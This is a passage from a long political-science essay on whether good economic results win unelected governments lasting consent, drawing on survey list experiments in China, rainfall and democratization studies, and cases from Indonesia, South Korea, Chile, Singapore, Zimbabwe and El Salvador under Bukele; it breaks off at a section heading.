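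Researchers can't simply subtract the Russian error from the Chinese results, because Frye's team interviewed people in person, while most of the Chinese studies were online. Frye's team mentions a related project, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues' *Endogenous Popularity* (2022), in which a similar list experiment with online samples seemed to overstate support for Putin. Carter and colleagues found much the same results after excluding inattentive respondents, which rules out one source of error but not the others. A placebo list in China, perhaps about a foreign leader whom people can discuss freely, would help show how large the error is there.

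List experiments are also imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the harmless items add noise. Frye's estimate of 81 per cent, from a survey of about 1,600 people, had a margin of error running from 70 to 91 per cent. Blair and his co-authors calculated, in a corrected figure, that a list experiment with 2,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 3.9 percentage points. Direct questions in China may well be off by that much, but the calculation assumes that people count the items correctly.

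### Whether good results explain the support

Even sincere support may have little to do with performance. Truex reports that Chinese people whose own incomes have grown are more likely to support the regime, and that good public services can raise trust in local government. But much of the research behind such findings uses direct questions, and preference falsification can distort the answers in ways that are easy to miss.

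Suppose the state gives a pension to some villagers and not to others, and half of each group truly trusts the county's officials. If another 20 per cent of the villagers with pensions pretend to trust the officials, but only another 10 per cent of those without pensions do, a survey will find trust of 70 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The pension will seem to have raised trust by ten points, when it has only raised the share of villagers who pretend.

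Li and colleagues looked for this effect in two large national surveys. In the 2014 survey, interviewers asked people directly how much they trusted county or district officials. The 2015 survey included a list experiment, in which interviewers asked a control group how many of four kinds of people they trusted (doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers) and asked a treatment group the same question with the officials added to the list. The researchers compared about 14,400 people from the 2014 survey with about 12,200 from the 2015 survey, all from the same 74 areas. Trust in the officials was 37.8 per cent in the direct question and 23.4 per cent in the list experiment.

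In the direct survey, people with health insurance, a pension or a place in a new rural pension scheme reported more trust in county officials. In the list experiment, none of the three benefits had a statistically significant link with trust. The estimates were near zero or negative, so imprecision alone doesn't explain the lack of a link. People with higher household incomes trusted the officials less.

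Since the two surveys differed in year and wording, Li and colleagues checked the result another way. Rural people generally became eligible for the new pension at 60. People just over and just under 60 should be about equally inclined to exaggerate their trust, so comparing them removes most of the distortion even with a direct question. They found no jump in trust at 60.

This is good evidence that welfare benefits did not win county officials much trust, but the central government may have got the credit instead. Chinese people commonly praise Beijing for good policies and blame local officials for bad ones, and Truex notes that the central government encourages this. Li and colleagues expect direct questions to distort results even more for national leaders, but they did not test whether the same benefits raised trust in Beijing.

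The other list experiments give further reasons for doubt. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes, but not those with low incomes, overstated their trust in government. This would make prosperity look like a stronger source of support than it is. In the surveys by Carter and colleagues, income had no consistent link with support once people could answer indirectly. People with a college education were 10 to 20 points more supportive than people who had left school early, though not on every question. Carter and colleagues suggest that political teaching may have worked, which would not count as performance legitimacy, or that graduates may be grateful for a job market that has favoured them, which would.

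Support can also grow for reasons unrelated to results. Buckley and colleagues raise the possibility that people support a leader because he appears popular. If so, preference falsification could create some sincere support. Participation may matter too, even in China. Truex cites the political scientist Melanie Manion's finding that village elections increased trust in the lowest level of government, but mainly where villagers had a meaningful choice of candidates.

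### Pessimism since the boom

If good results produce support, worse ones should reduce it, so slower growth is another test. A team led by the sociologist Martin Whyte surveyed people across China in 2004, 2009 and 2014, and ran three new surveys in 2023. Whyte told WAMC's *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows* (2024) that large majorities in the earlier rounds said their families were better off than five years before. Ren Mu, who teaches international affairs at Texas A&M University, told the same programme that Chinese people had not much minded inequality as long as they were getting richer themselves.

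By 2023, only 38.8 per cent of respondents said life had improved for their families over the previous five years, and about 47 per cent were optimistic about the next five, according to BusinessNow.mt. In earlier surveys, both figures were roughly 60 to 77 per cent.

*Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the study that compares the surveys, also found that respondents in 2023 put more weight on unequal opportunities, and less on individual merit, when explaining why some people are rich and others poor. A family can blame a poor year on its own bad luck or lack of effort without thinking any worse of the government, but if it blames unfair opportunities, it is already criticising how the country works. The study nevertheless concludes that these changes do not point to an imminent threat to political stability.

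The comparison is about inequality and opportunity, so it cannot show whether support for the CCP also fell. In February 2025, Truex saw growing economic dissatisfaction but thought general support for the political system remained robust. Truex added that support for Xi's own policies might be weaker.

If support for the system has survived the slowdown, the boom years may have built up real attachment, as premise 2 predicts. Alternatively, people may have become more afraid to complain, or the slowdown's effect on support may take years to appear, as it did in the democracies that Claassen and Magalhães studied. Another poll with direct questions could not separate fear from attachment.

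### How much support is left

Most people in China probably support the central leadership, but the usual figure of 90 per cent is too high. List experiments put support between 65 and 88 per cent. Those estimates may be too low because respondents undercount the items on their list, or too high because some are still afraid, and the existing studies cannot show which error is larger. Truex thinks that the CCP has broad support, but not the near-unanimous support it often claims. Truex has also never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, two minorities with particular reason to fear the state, so even a perfect correction for preference falsification would leave out their views.

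It is much harder to say how much of this support comes from performance. Rising incomes probably explain some of it, but none of these studies can measure the share, and the one that tested welfare benefits most carefully found no effect on trust in the officials who helped deliver them. China therefore shows that an unelected government with a strong economic record can have the sincere support of most of its people. It is weaker evidence that the record won that support, or that the support would last without a strong record.

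## How consent breaks down, in failure and in success

By official figures, China's economy has not shrunk over a full year since 1976, so the Chinese evidence cannot show how a deep slump affects support for an unelected government. Many other unelected governments have been through deep slumps, and some fell. A few lost power while their economies were booming, which is harder to explain if good results win lasting consent.

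### Droughts and dictatorships

When a dictatorship falls during a recession, the recession may not have caused its fall. Investors might have pulled their money out because they saw that the regime was in trouble. Economists therefore look for shocks that politics could not have caused, such as bad weather.

Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, studied 154 countries between 1963 and 2007. They used rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth unrelated to a country's politics. Faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run. According to Good Authority's summary of their work, *Drought and Democratization* (2010), a one-year recession that lowered an autocracy's growth by 6 percentage points raised its chance of significant democratic reform the next year by 8 points.

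*Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) used rainfall alone to study 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. Among the countries that were not yet democracies, 10 per cent less rain cut income per head by about 0.95 per cent and raised the chance of a transition to democracy about a year later by 1.25 percentage points. Each temporary 1 per cent loss of income therefore raised the chance of a transition by about 1.3 points (1.25 ÷ 0.95). Burke and Leigh's estimate gives almost the same rate (8 ÷ 6), although the two studies measure democratic change differently.

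In an average year, 3.6 per cent of the non-democracies in the African sample became democracies. A 1 per cent loss of income would raise that to 4.9 per cent, and a 3 per cent loss would raise it to 7.5 per cent if the effect grows in proportion. Even at that doubled rate, more than nine in ten of these regimes would survive the year. Brückner and Ciccone also estimate a much larger increase, of 23.5 percentage points, for any year in which income drops below its trend, so the estimate depends heavily on how one measures a slump.

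The calculation assumes that rain affects politics only by changing incomes. Brückner and Ciccone mention two ways this could be wrong. Floods can block roads and make it harder for people to gather, and droughts can drive young men into the cities, where protests are easier to organise. They found that rain had no significant effect on income or democracy in countries with small farm sectors, which suggests that it does not affect politics directly. But a drought would also drive fewer people off the land in those countries, so this result does not rule out an effect through migration.

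*Democratic Tipping Points* (Ciccone and Ismailov, 2020) offers a better test, because crops suffer from too much rain as well as too little. In the 32 most agricultural countries, democratization became more likely in both very dry and very wet years, and was least likely at about the rainfall best for crops. If flooded roads were the explanation, dictators should have been safest in the wettest years.

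The evidence linking rain to national income is weaker. When Brückner and Ciccone used a different set of rainfall data for the same years, they found no significant effect on income. They attribute this to a shortage of rain gauges, which fell from an average of 40 per country in the 1960s to 8 after 2000. Ciccone and Ismailov also found no significant effect on national income, which they attribute to poor income statistics. So bad harvests fairly clearly make democratization more likely, but the figure of 1.3 points is much less certain.

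These findings also apply only to brief shocks. When Brückner and Ciccone compared changes in income with later transitions without using rainfall, they found no link. They suggest that a permanent income loss may have a different effect from a temporary one, and that errors in the income figures may hide part of the effect.

A slump can also make a regime more authoritarian. In *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within*, Knutsen and Djuve used data on more than 2,000 regimes in about 200 countries from 1789 to 2018. They found that economic crises tend to come before changes directed by the rulers, but only changes that did not liberalise the regime, including self-coups, in which leaders in office seize extra powers. In a plain-language summary, Djuve and Knutsen conclude that crises "rarely pressure incumbents to democratize". Their finding is compatible with the weather studies,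 because protesters or rival elites can force a transition that the rulers did not want.

### Lost faith or a cheaper protest

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that a recession weakens a dictatorship because people take it as a sign of incompetence and stop believing in the regime. On this view, good results had won the regime some real support, and bad results destroyed it.

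The economists Daron Acemoglu and Robinson have another explanation, which does not require anyone to change their mind about the government. A day of protest means a day's lost income, and people earn less in a bad year. Those who always disliked the regime therefore have less to lose by fighting it. The rulers could promise cheaper food, but everyone knows they could break that promise after the next good harvest. Protesters therefore hold out for a change that is harder to reverse, such as free elections. In an appendix to their study, Burke and Leigh model their own mechanism as a game between an autocrat and the citizens.

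If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the good years produced only acquiescence, not consent. People put up with the government because they had too much to lose by opposing it. One point in favour of their theory is that a drought is nobody's fault and is little evidence of how competent rulers are. But people may blame their rulers anyway. Good Authority quotes the writer Jared Diamond, who said that a drought in the Maya kingdoms was "tantamount to the breaking of a royal promise". The rainfall studies cannot show which theory is right, because both predict more transitions after a bad harvest.

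### Indonesia's thirty good years

General Suharto took control of Indonesia after a failed coup in 1965, while the army and its allies were killing at least half a million people. The economy was in ruins, but it grew by an average of 7 per cent a year from 1967 to 1997, enough to make it more than seven times as large (Hofman, Rodrick-Jones and Thee, 2004, *Indonesia*). The official poverty rate fell from over 60 per cent in the mid-1960s to 11 per cent in 1996. Critics thought the poverty line was too low, but few people doubted that life had improved. In September 1997 the United Nations Development Programme gave Suharto a citation praising this record, as Inter Press Service reported.

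By then the crisis had begun. Thailand's currency had collapsed in July 1997, and investors started to sell Indonesia's rupiah too. Many Indonesian companies had large short-term foreign debts, which grew as the rupiah fell. In 1998 the economy shrank by 14 per cent and inflation peaked at 80 per cent. Hofman and colleagues put poverty at almost 28 per cent at its peak, while Booth's *Policy drift* cites an estimate of 33 per cent.

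A compliant assembly re-elected Suharto early in 1998. The government then sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and transport as part of a rescue agreement with the International Monetary Fund, and protests spread. Suharto resigned on 21 May, ten months into the economic crisis, despite three decades of growth under his rule.

Suharto's support may have been weaker than it looked even before the crisis. Hofman and colleagues describe a growing belief in the 1990s that the benefits of growth were going to people with ties to the political elite. Living standards had risen for most people, but everyday life had also become more unjust. Booth notes that people were already protesting more openly against the government in early 1997, when almost everyone still thought the economy was strong. Because the regime restricted speech and public meetings, nobody can say how many Indonesians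 sincerely supported it in the good years.

A boom before a crisis seems to add little to the risk of revolution. An old theory holds that revolts break out when a long rise in living standards ends in a sudden drop, because people have come to expect steady improvement. *Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen 2014) tested this theory with data from 150 countries. Slow growth did make revolutions more likely, but the crisis itself accounted for most of the pattern.

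Malaysia went through the same regional crisis, and its government survived. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky attributes the difference to the people each regime depended on. In Indonesia, some of Suharto's backers could move their wealth abroad and others could not, so they wanted incompatible policies, and the government's response was incoherent. Malaysia's ruling coalition had no such split and could take drastic measures. If Pepinsky is right, Suharto fell partly because his allies were divided. Ordinary Indonesians may have withdrawn their support too, but that alone might not have removed him.

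### Why success can also undermine a regime

Huntington described what he called a performance dilemma in *The Third Wave* (1991), a book about the countries that became democracies after 1974. Poor results discredit a dictatorship as a whole because its people, unlike voters in a democracy, cannot replace the government while keeping the political system. But good results can also undermine a dictatorship, since generals who seize power to defeat an insurgency or rescue the economy lose their excuse for ruling once they have done it. Similarly, if a city introduced an AI system to clear its housing backlog, residents might well ask why the system should still have the final say once the backlog was gone.

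According to the modernisation argument, which goes back to Lipset, more people go to university, move to cities and earn a living that does not depend on the state as their country grows richer. On this view, they then want a say in how the country is run, so a dictatorship's success gradually leads more people to reject it.

Rich countries are more often democracies than poor ones. But Brückner and Ciccone point out that Acemoglu, Robinson and others, in more recent work, found no link between income and democracy when they compared each country with itself at other times. Something in a country's history may have made it both rich and democratic, in which case growth alone would not bring democracy.

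The political change may also lag far behind a change in values. The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* (2020) reports on surveys in 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016. People who valued deference and group loyalty tended to support their regime, democratic or not, while people who valued free speech and independent courts were more critical. These liberal values were spreading fastest in the authoritarian countries that had modernised fastest, especially among young, educated people in cities. Such people may be unhappy with the government in a democracy without preferring another system, but many of those in autocracies do prefer one. The article concludes that the most effective authoritarian regimes are gradually bringing about their own end.

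In the same surveys, people's support for a regime depended very little on how well their own family was doing. It depended more on whether the government treated rich and poor alike, and still more on whether it fought corruption and solved the country's main problems. Rising household incomes might therefore add less to a government's support than its leaders expect.

These surveys used direct questions, and Robinson and Tannenberg found that wealthy, urban and younger people in China were among those who hid their views most. If that is true elsewhere in Asia, the surveys understate discontent in the groups the modernisation argument is about. But the argument is also weak because it sets no deadline. A regime that has lasted seventy years may still be undermining itself, so its survival can never quite prove the argument wrong.

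### South Korea and Chile

South Korea is probably the best example of a dictatorship that succeeded and then lost power. General Park Chung-hee seized control in 1961, when income per head was around 100 dollars a year. By 1987 it was over 3,000 dollars, and the economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year. Park was dead by then, and another general, Chun Doo-hwan, was in charge.

In April 1987 Chun broke off talks about a new constitution. The public had also learned that police had tortured a student to death. Students had protested for years, but in June office workers joined them on the streets of Seoul. On 29 June Roh Tae-woo, Chun's chosen successor, agreed to direct presidential elections. The economy was not in a slump, so a slump cannot explain the timing.

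South Korea had been through a slump a few years earlier, with the opposite result. Park's intelligence chief shot him dead in October 1979, and the economy shrank in 1980. Students and workers demanded democracy then too, but Chun took power and his troops killed large numbers of protesters in Gwangju. The country was poorer in 1980 and had a smaller middle class, so this contrast fits the modernisation argument well.

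But other things had changed besides income. Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games in 1988, and the United States was urging Chun not to send in the army. A massacre would have harmed the regime far more than it had in 1980. The protesters may have won for that reason, even if support for democracy had not grown since then.

Roh still won the presidency in the election that followed in December 1987, taking about 37 per cent of the vote against an opposition split between two candidates. More than a third of voters were content to be governed by the old regime's man, provided that they could choose him. Some of them may have approved of what the regime had delivered and still rejected its claim to rule without asking them, an attitude that fits Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support.

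Chile is a rarer case because its dictatorship held a direct vote on its ruler's future and counted the votes honestly. General Augusto Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973. His government's 1980 constitution required a vote in 1988 on whether he should have eight more years. On 5 October, 56 per cent voted No and 44 per cent voted Yes. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

Economic failure does not explain the timing here either. Chile's economy shrank by more than a tenth in 1982, and large protests began the next year, but Pinochet survived them. In 1988 the economy was growing by about 7 per cent, and he lost the vote. About 45 per cent of the population was still poor in 1987 by official figures, so many voters had seen little of the recovery. Others were voting against a government that had killed or "disappeared" some 3,000 people. The result therefore does not show that satisfied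 Chileans chose freedom over prosperity. Nor does it show when Chileans formed the views they expressed in 1988, because the constitution set the date of the vote.

Scholars discuss Chile and South Korea because their regimes gave way, so a test of whether success usually undermines a dictatorship must also include successful regimes that are still in power.

### Singapore

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959. The city has since gone from a poor port to one of the richest places in the world, with a highly educated population. Both Huntington's dilemma and the modernisation argument suggest that the party should have lost power long ago. But in the general election of 3 May 2025 it won 65.6 per cent of the vote, up from 61.2 per cent in 2020, and took 87 of the 97 elected seats in parliament.

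Voting in Singapore is secret and the count is honest, so these results are much better evidence of support than a survey in China. More than three-quarters of residents live in public housing, and few governments affect their citizens' daily lives so visibly. Singapore is strong evidence for premise 2, the claim that rulers who deliver good results win lasting consent.

But the contest is unequal. The government tightly restricts protests, party leaders have sued opponents for defamation, and a committee appointed by the prime minister draws the constituency boundaries. The party won nine-tenths of the elected seats with about two-thirds of the vote. Singaporeans can withdraw their consent at the ballot box, but it is only partly revocable because people who want to organise an alternative face obstacles that the ruling party does not.

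Elections may also be one reason the results have stayed good. In 2011 the party's share of the vote fell to 60 per cent, its lowest since independence. Housing and immigration had angered voters, and the government then built more public housing and admitted foreign workers more slowly. A ruler who never faced a vote would have had less warning and less reason to change course. Singapore therefore gives little support to the idea that good results would continue, or keep winning public consent, if the public could no longer punish the government for bad ones.

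### Regimes that survive ruin

Some governments stay in power after catastrophic results. North Korea's regime survived a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (Imam and Temple, 2023) names Zimbabwe in 2008 and Venezuela in 2013 among the major economic collapses of this century. Nicolás Maduro remained president of Venezuela for more than a decade after its collapse began, although his government had oil revenue to draw on.

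Zimbabwe's elections recorded what people thought. The country voted in March 2008, when prices were rising so fast that the currency was becoming worthless. By the official count, President Robert Mugabe won 43 per cent of the vote and his opponent, Morgan Tsvangirai, won 48 per cent, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round. Mugabe's supporters and security forces then attacked opposition voters, and Tsvangirai withdrew. Mugabe stayed in office until the army removed him in 2017, and his party stayed in power after that.

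*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) helps explain such cases by describing how autocracies respond to threats from three groups. They win support from ordinary citizens through results or beliefs, which is called legitimation. They use repression against organised opponents, from shooting demonstrators to denying someone a job. They keep members of their own elite, such as generals and business leaders, loyal through co-optation, often by giving them money or posts. In 2008 Mugabe had lost the support of much of the public, but the security forces were still loyal to him and he could use violence.

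Good results help with all three tasks, because growth also pays for police and favours. Gerschewski compares a typical regime to a plate spinner who needs a constant supply of money and power to keep every plate moving. When the money runs out, the plates fall. In Indonesia, the crisis angered the public and divided the regime's business allies within a few months. A regime that needed fewer resources, or had income that did not come from its people, might have coped better.

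### Trading good results for a passive public

Gerschewski, in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, argues that stable autocracies tend to combine these methods in one of two patterns, and tests the theory on 45 regimes in East Asia since the Second World War. In the first pattern, an over-politicizing regime makes private life political, mobilises people around an ideology and against an enemy, and uses the enemy to justify harsh repression. North Korea in the 1950s and 1960s is a clear example.

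A de-politicizing regime offers people order, security and a rising standard of living, and in return expects them to stay out of politics. Gerschewski writes that such a regime aims to turn citizens into "apathetic followers". It relies on milder repression, because open violence is hard to reconcile with a claim to rule for people's benefit. A regime can use an ideology to present its victims as enemies of the nation, but it can't justify violence against them by pointing to economic growth.

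Suharto's government fit this pattern in many ways. It left economic policy to expert economists, kept ordinary people out of politics, and pointed to growth as its justification. That worked as long as the economy grew. When the economy collapsed, the people it had taught to stay out of politics had little reason to defend it.

A government that invites people to judge it by results may later fail to meet that standard. East Germany moved towards this bargain in the 1970s, when its leaders came under pressure to give up utopian promises and let people judge them more by living standards. According to Gerschewski, the state could not deliver what people expected, and their disenchantment eventually helped to bring it down.

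The bargain also falls well short of consent. Gerschewski defines legitimation broadly enough to include "mere toleration", which makes sense in a theory about why regimes last. But someone who has stopped thinking about who governs has not accepted anyone's right to do so. Nor would residents who ignored a city's housing system as long as it kept providing flats. Their silence would keep the system in place, but the city would learn almost nothing from it about whether they thought the system was entitled to decide.

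### Losing consent and losing power

Most of the research on these questions measures what happens to regimes. Brückner and Ciccone used scores for how open and competitive a country's politics is, and Burke and Leigh also tracked changes in institutions. Neither study measured what people thought of their rulers. A drought may bring down a dictator without changing anyone's opinion, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, millions voted against the president, and the regime survived.

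Much also depends on how rulers respond when people turn against them. Djuve and Knutsen (2025) argue in *Citizen Action and Elite Responses* that leaders who face a mass movement sometimes democratize before they are forced to, and sometimes use the unrest as an excuse to remake the regime in their own interest. Roh's offer of elections in June 1987 looks like the first response. If Chun had sent in the army instead, South Koreans would have been just as opposed to military rule, but the country would not have moved to democracy that year.

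This matters for premise 2 because a successful regime may last just as easily because growth pays for a loyal army as because people consent to it, yet people often treat its survival as proof of consent. Votes that a ruler could lose, like Chile's in 1988 or Singapore's in 2025, are better evidence of consent, and very few autocracies have held them.

### How durable is support that rests on results?

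Regimes themselves are quite durable. Imam and Temple divided the period from 1971 to 2016 into five-year blocks and classified developing countries as growing, stagnating or collapsing, and as democracies or autocracies. Countries often moved between growth, stagnation and collapse, but they seldom changed their political system. Autocracies were only slightly more likely to become democracies after stagnation or collapse than after growth. Imam and Temple warn that there were too few such transitions to be confident about the difference, but most autocracies clearly survive periods of stagnation or collapse.

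Good results have not reliably secured public support. Suharto's record in Indonesia kept him in power only briefly once the crisis came, and Chile's recovery did not win Pinochet a majority. South Koreans forced their rulers to accept elections in the middle of a boom. Singapore's ruling party has kept its majority for more than six decades, but it has never faced a collapse like Indonesia's. None of these cases shows an unelected government keeping its people's willing support through a long period of poor results. The governments of North Korea and Zimbabwe survived such periods through heavy repression.

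An unelected government is also less likely to sustain good results. Imam and Temple found that growth was more likely to continue in democracies, while in autocracies stagnation was more likely to turn into economic collapse, and collapses lasted longer. They do not claim that autocracy causes these problems, but they mention one plausible reason, which is that democracies can more easily remove failing leaders. If so, a ruler who relies on performance and cannot be removed risks longer slumps and has fewer other sources of support during them.

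A return to good results does not usually restore the old regime either. Ciccone and Ismailov found that a typical drop in rainfall lowered farm output by about 1 per cent, in that year only. Yet it made a dictatorship 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be a democracy soon afterwards, and 2 to 3 points more likely ten years later. In the countries they studied, between 50 and 70 per cent of new democracies were still democracies after a decade, depending on the definition of democracy.

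## When popular leaders remove the means of withdrawing consent

An elected leader can have the sincere support of most people and still make it harder for them to withdraw it later. Nayib Bukele, president of El Salvador since June 2019, is an example. Salvadorans support him mainly because the street gangs that used to terrorise them have lost their power. His party has used that support to remove most of the limits on his power.

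### A much safer country

El Salvador had about 6,650 homicides in 2015, about 3,350 in 2018 and 1,147 in 2021, according to official figures. Over one weekend in March 2022, gangs killed 87 people. The government declared a state of exception, which suspended rights such as a detainee's right to a lawyer, and began mass arrests. Homicides fell to 495 that year and 114 in 2024. The police counted four homicides in October 2026, against 240 in October 2018 (Parada, *El Salvador registra una reducción del 98% en los homicidios*, 2026). The total for 2026 had reached 61 by 17 November (Parada, *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026*, 2026).

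Prensa Libre's *¿El país más seguro del mundo?* (2026) notes that these figures are debated. Critics object that the official count leaves out suspects shot by police and soldiers, prisoners who die in custody, and some bodies found in hidden graves. Salvadoran human rights groups have recorded more than 400 deaths in custody since March 2022. Even if all of those were killings, they would add about 90 a year, which would more than double the count for 2026 but leave it far below the 1,147 of 2021.

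People's own experience also suggests a large fall in crime. In May 2026 the Central American University (UCA), a Jesuit university in San Salvador, interviewed 1,271 people in their homes. In UCA's *Resultados generales* (2026), 96.6 per cent said crime had fallen under Bukele. Only 43 said they had been victims of a crime since January, and just one named the most recent offence as extortion, which gangs used to commit against shops and bus drivers across the country.

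The state of exception's share of the credit is less clear. About two-thirds of the fall in homicides since 2018 had happened by the end of 2021. In December 2021 the United States Treasury accused Bukele's government of secretly giving gang leaders money and privileges to keep killings down, which Bukele denied. But the gangs lost their hold on neighbourhoods only after the mass arrests, which is the change most Salvadorans noticed.

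Voters rewarded him for it in February 2024, giving Bukele a second term with almost 85 per cent of the vote and his party, Nuevas Ideas, 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature. The president of the electoral tribunal reported irregularities in the count, but the margin was too wide for them to explain Bukele's victory. A UCA poll a few months later found 91.3 per cent approval, according to Centroamerica360's *Bukele con altos índices de aprobación en quinto año de gestión*. Since the vote was secret and gave a similar result, most of that approval was probably sincere.

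### How the limits went

The first big change came before the mass arrests. In February 2021, Nuevas Ideas won 56 of the assembly's then 84 seats. On 1 May, the new assembly's first day, it dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional court, and appointed replacements the same night. Colón and Ramazzini (2026), in *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition*, call the removals illegal and quote the electoral expert Malcolm Cartagena, who said they "completely broke the balance of power".

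Earlier judges had interpreted the constitution as requiring a president to wait ten years before running again. In September 2021 the new judges ruled that Bukele could seek a second term in a row. In 2023, less than a year before the election, the assembly cut its own size from 84 seats to 60 and the number of municipalities from 262 to 44. Smaller parties found it harder to win seats, and in 2024 Nuevas Ideas won 90 per cent of the seats with about 70 per cent of the legislative vote.

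The next change attracted less attention abroad but may matter more. Constitutional amendments had to be approved by one assembly and ratified by the next, so voters could elect a different assembly in between. In January 2025 the assembly gave itself the power to amend the constitution with a three-quarters majority, without ratification by the next assembly. It used that power on 31 July, voting 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six, abolish the second round of presidential elections, and bring the next election forward from 2029 to 2027.

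Political parties have since lost the right to nominate judges to the electoral tribunal, and its new president is a Nuevas Ideas insider. Colón and Ramazzini also report that the state has refused to pay opposition parties their public campaign funding. If Bukele wins on 28 February 2027 and completes the term, he will have governed for 14 years.

### Opinion and repression in late 2026

Bukele remains extremely popular. A CID Gallup poll put his approval at 94 per cent in October (Diario El Mundo, *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población*, 2026). A *La Prensa Gráfica* poll found 88.1 per cent approval and 8.7 per cent disapproval (Muth, *Latest poll results in El Salvador*, 2026). Only 3.2 per cent planned to vote for an opposition candidate, and at least 60 per cent had not heard of each candidate.

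His party is less popular than he is. The newspaper's polling unit found that 55.1 per cent backed Nuevas Ideas in November and 41.2 per cent named no party, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele's Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026). In UCA's May poll, 22.7 per cent wanted a new party unlike all the others, and only 4 per cent wanted one of the existing opposition parties to govern.

The state of exception is still in force. In November the assembly extended it for the 57th time, until 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). The authorities have arrested more than 93,000 people, and El Salvador imprisons a larger share of its people than any other country. By the government's own account, almost 90 per cent of the detainees have not been convicted (La Nación, *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*).

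Courts have begun to try alleged gang members in groups. Muth describes a single trial of 564 that opened in December. Human Rights Watch found in *El Salvador* (2026) that judges were convicting hundreds of people at a time on weak evidence, who had no real chance to defend themselves. Avelar used court records and interviews with defence lawyers to show in *Mass trials without due process in El Salvador* (2026) that prosecutors have relied on secretive police files and anonymous allegations.

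The government has also moved against its critics. In May 2025, police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who investigated corruption for the human rights group Cristosal. Two months later, Cristosal closed its offices in the country. In UCA's 2026 poll, 55.8 per cent of respondents thought someone who publicly criticised the government was very or somewhat likely to suffer for it. About a fifth of all respondents expected such a critic to go to jail.

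Oddly, these fears seem to have eased. YSUCA's *El miedo es ocupado por el gobierno* (2024) reports that 60 per cent of respondents to UCA's 2024 poll were more careful about sharing political opinions. By 2026 the figure was 50.2 per cent. People may feel safer, or they may have become less willing to tell an interviewer they are afraid. Either way, half the population is being careful about what it says about politics, so the polls probably overstate Bukele's support somewhat.

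### Approval now and the power to withdraw it

Approval polls measure what people think of a leader today, but whether people can withdraw their consent depends on what would happen if they changed their minds, which no poll can measure. In El Salvador, approval has hardly moved in five years, while it has become much harder for people to act on disapproval.

Suppose Bukele wins in February 2027 and the economy then collapses, cutting his approval to 35 per cent by 2029. This is plausible, since 71 per cent of people in UCA's poll already named an economic problem as the country's worst. Under the old rules, he could not have run again, and his successor would have faced a second round against a single opponent. Under the new rules, the next presidential election would be in 2033 and he could stand in it. With no second round, 35 per cent might be enough to beat a divided opposition, as 37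 per cent was for Roh Tae-woo in South Korea. If his opponents doubted the count, they would have to appeal to a tribunal run by a member of his party.

They could not easily restore the old rules either. Putting back the term limit would take at least two-thirds of the assembly, or 40 seats, and the opposition now has three. A big enough majority might still vote him out, because the ballot remains secret, but it would have to be much bigger and better organised than the majority that could have removed him in 2021.

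Popularity helped bring this about. The public gave the government its highest score, 8.51 out of 10, in UCA's 2021 survey, according to Álvarez (2026), who directs the university's polling institute. That year the assembly replaced the judges, and only a landslide could have given one party enough seats to do it. The later steps required less public support. When the assembly ended term limits altogether in 2025, the score had slipped to 7.85, the second lowest of the eight surveys. By then there was no independent court to object, and the assembly could change the constitution without waiting for an election.

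People also give up a safeguard easily when they have no wish to use it. A Salvadoran who planned to vote for Bukele anyway would not have noticed any loss when the term limit ended. She would notice it only if she turned against him, and by then it would be too late to defend the limit. Similarly, a city might find it easiest to close its housing appeals office when residents are happiest with the AI system that allocates flats, because few people would be appealing and the office would look like a waste of money.

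In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez was a popular elected president when his allies packed the supreme court in 2004, and voters themselves abolished term limits in a 2009 referendum. In 2015, with the economy failing under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the opposition won two-thirds of the legislature. The supreme court then stripped the legislature of its powers. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner of the 2024 presidential election, although the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that its candidate had won by a wide margin.

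Voters can sometimes still remove a government that has weakened the checks on its power. Poland's Law and Justice party took control of the country's constitutional court after winning power in 2015, and voters removed it from government in 2023. But the party never had enough seats to amend the constitution, and it faced large opposition parties and a strong independent press. These constraints are far weaker in El Salvador.

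### The case for letting voters choose

Bukele's defenders answer that Salvadorans knew what they were doing. When voters re-elected him by an enormous margin in February 2024, the state of exception was almost two years old, and everyone knew about the judges and the ban on re-election. In May 2026, 80.6 per cent of people wanted him to have another term and 68.9 per cent wanted the state of exception to continue. Anyone who tells them they should have valued courts and term limits more is claiming to know their interests better than they do.

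Many of them also remember life under those limits. Muth, who is critical of the government, writes that almost everyone in El Salvador knows of someone wrongly arrested, but that people also remember paying extortion and risking death by crossing from one gang's territory into another's. They never consented to gang rule, and independent courts and competing parties had failed to free them from it, so it was reasonable to take a chance on a president who promised to do so.

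Democracy doesn't require term limits either. Britain and Germany have none for their heads of government, and Bukele has pointed out that "almost all countries have amended their constitutions".

This is a strong argument for his right to govern after 2024, but a weaker one for everything his party has done since. His party passed the July 2025 amendments in a single day, without a referendum. People who want Bukele to have a third term have not necessarily agreed to allow him a sixth. In the same UCA poll, 85.5 per cent called respect for the constitution very important, although some of them may think that amending it is compatible with respecting it. Heads of government in Britain and Germany have no term limits, but parliament can remove them at any time. El Salvador has removed its term limit without adding any such check.

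### Who the majority cannot speak for

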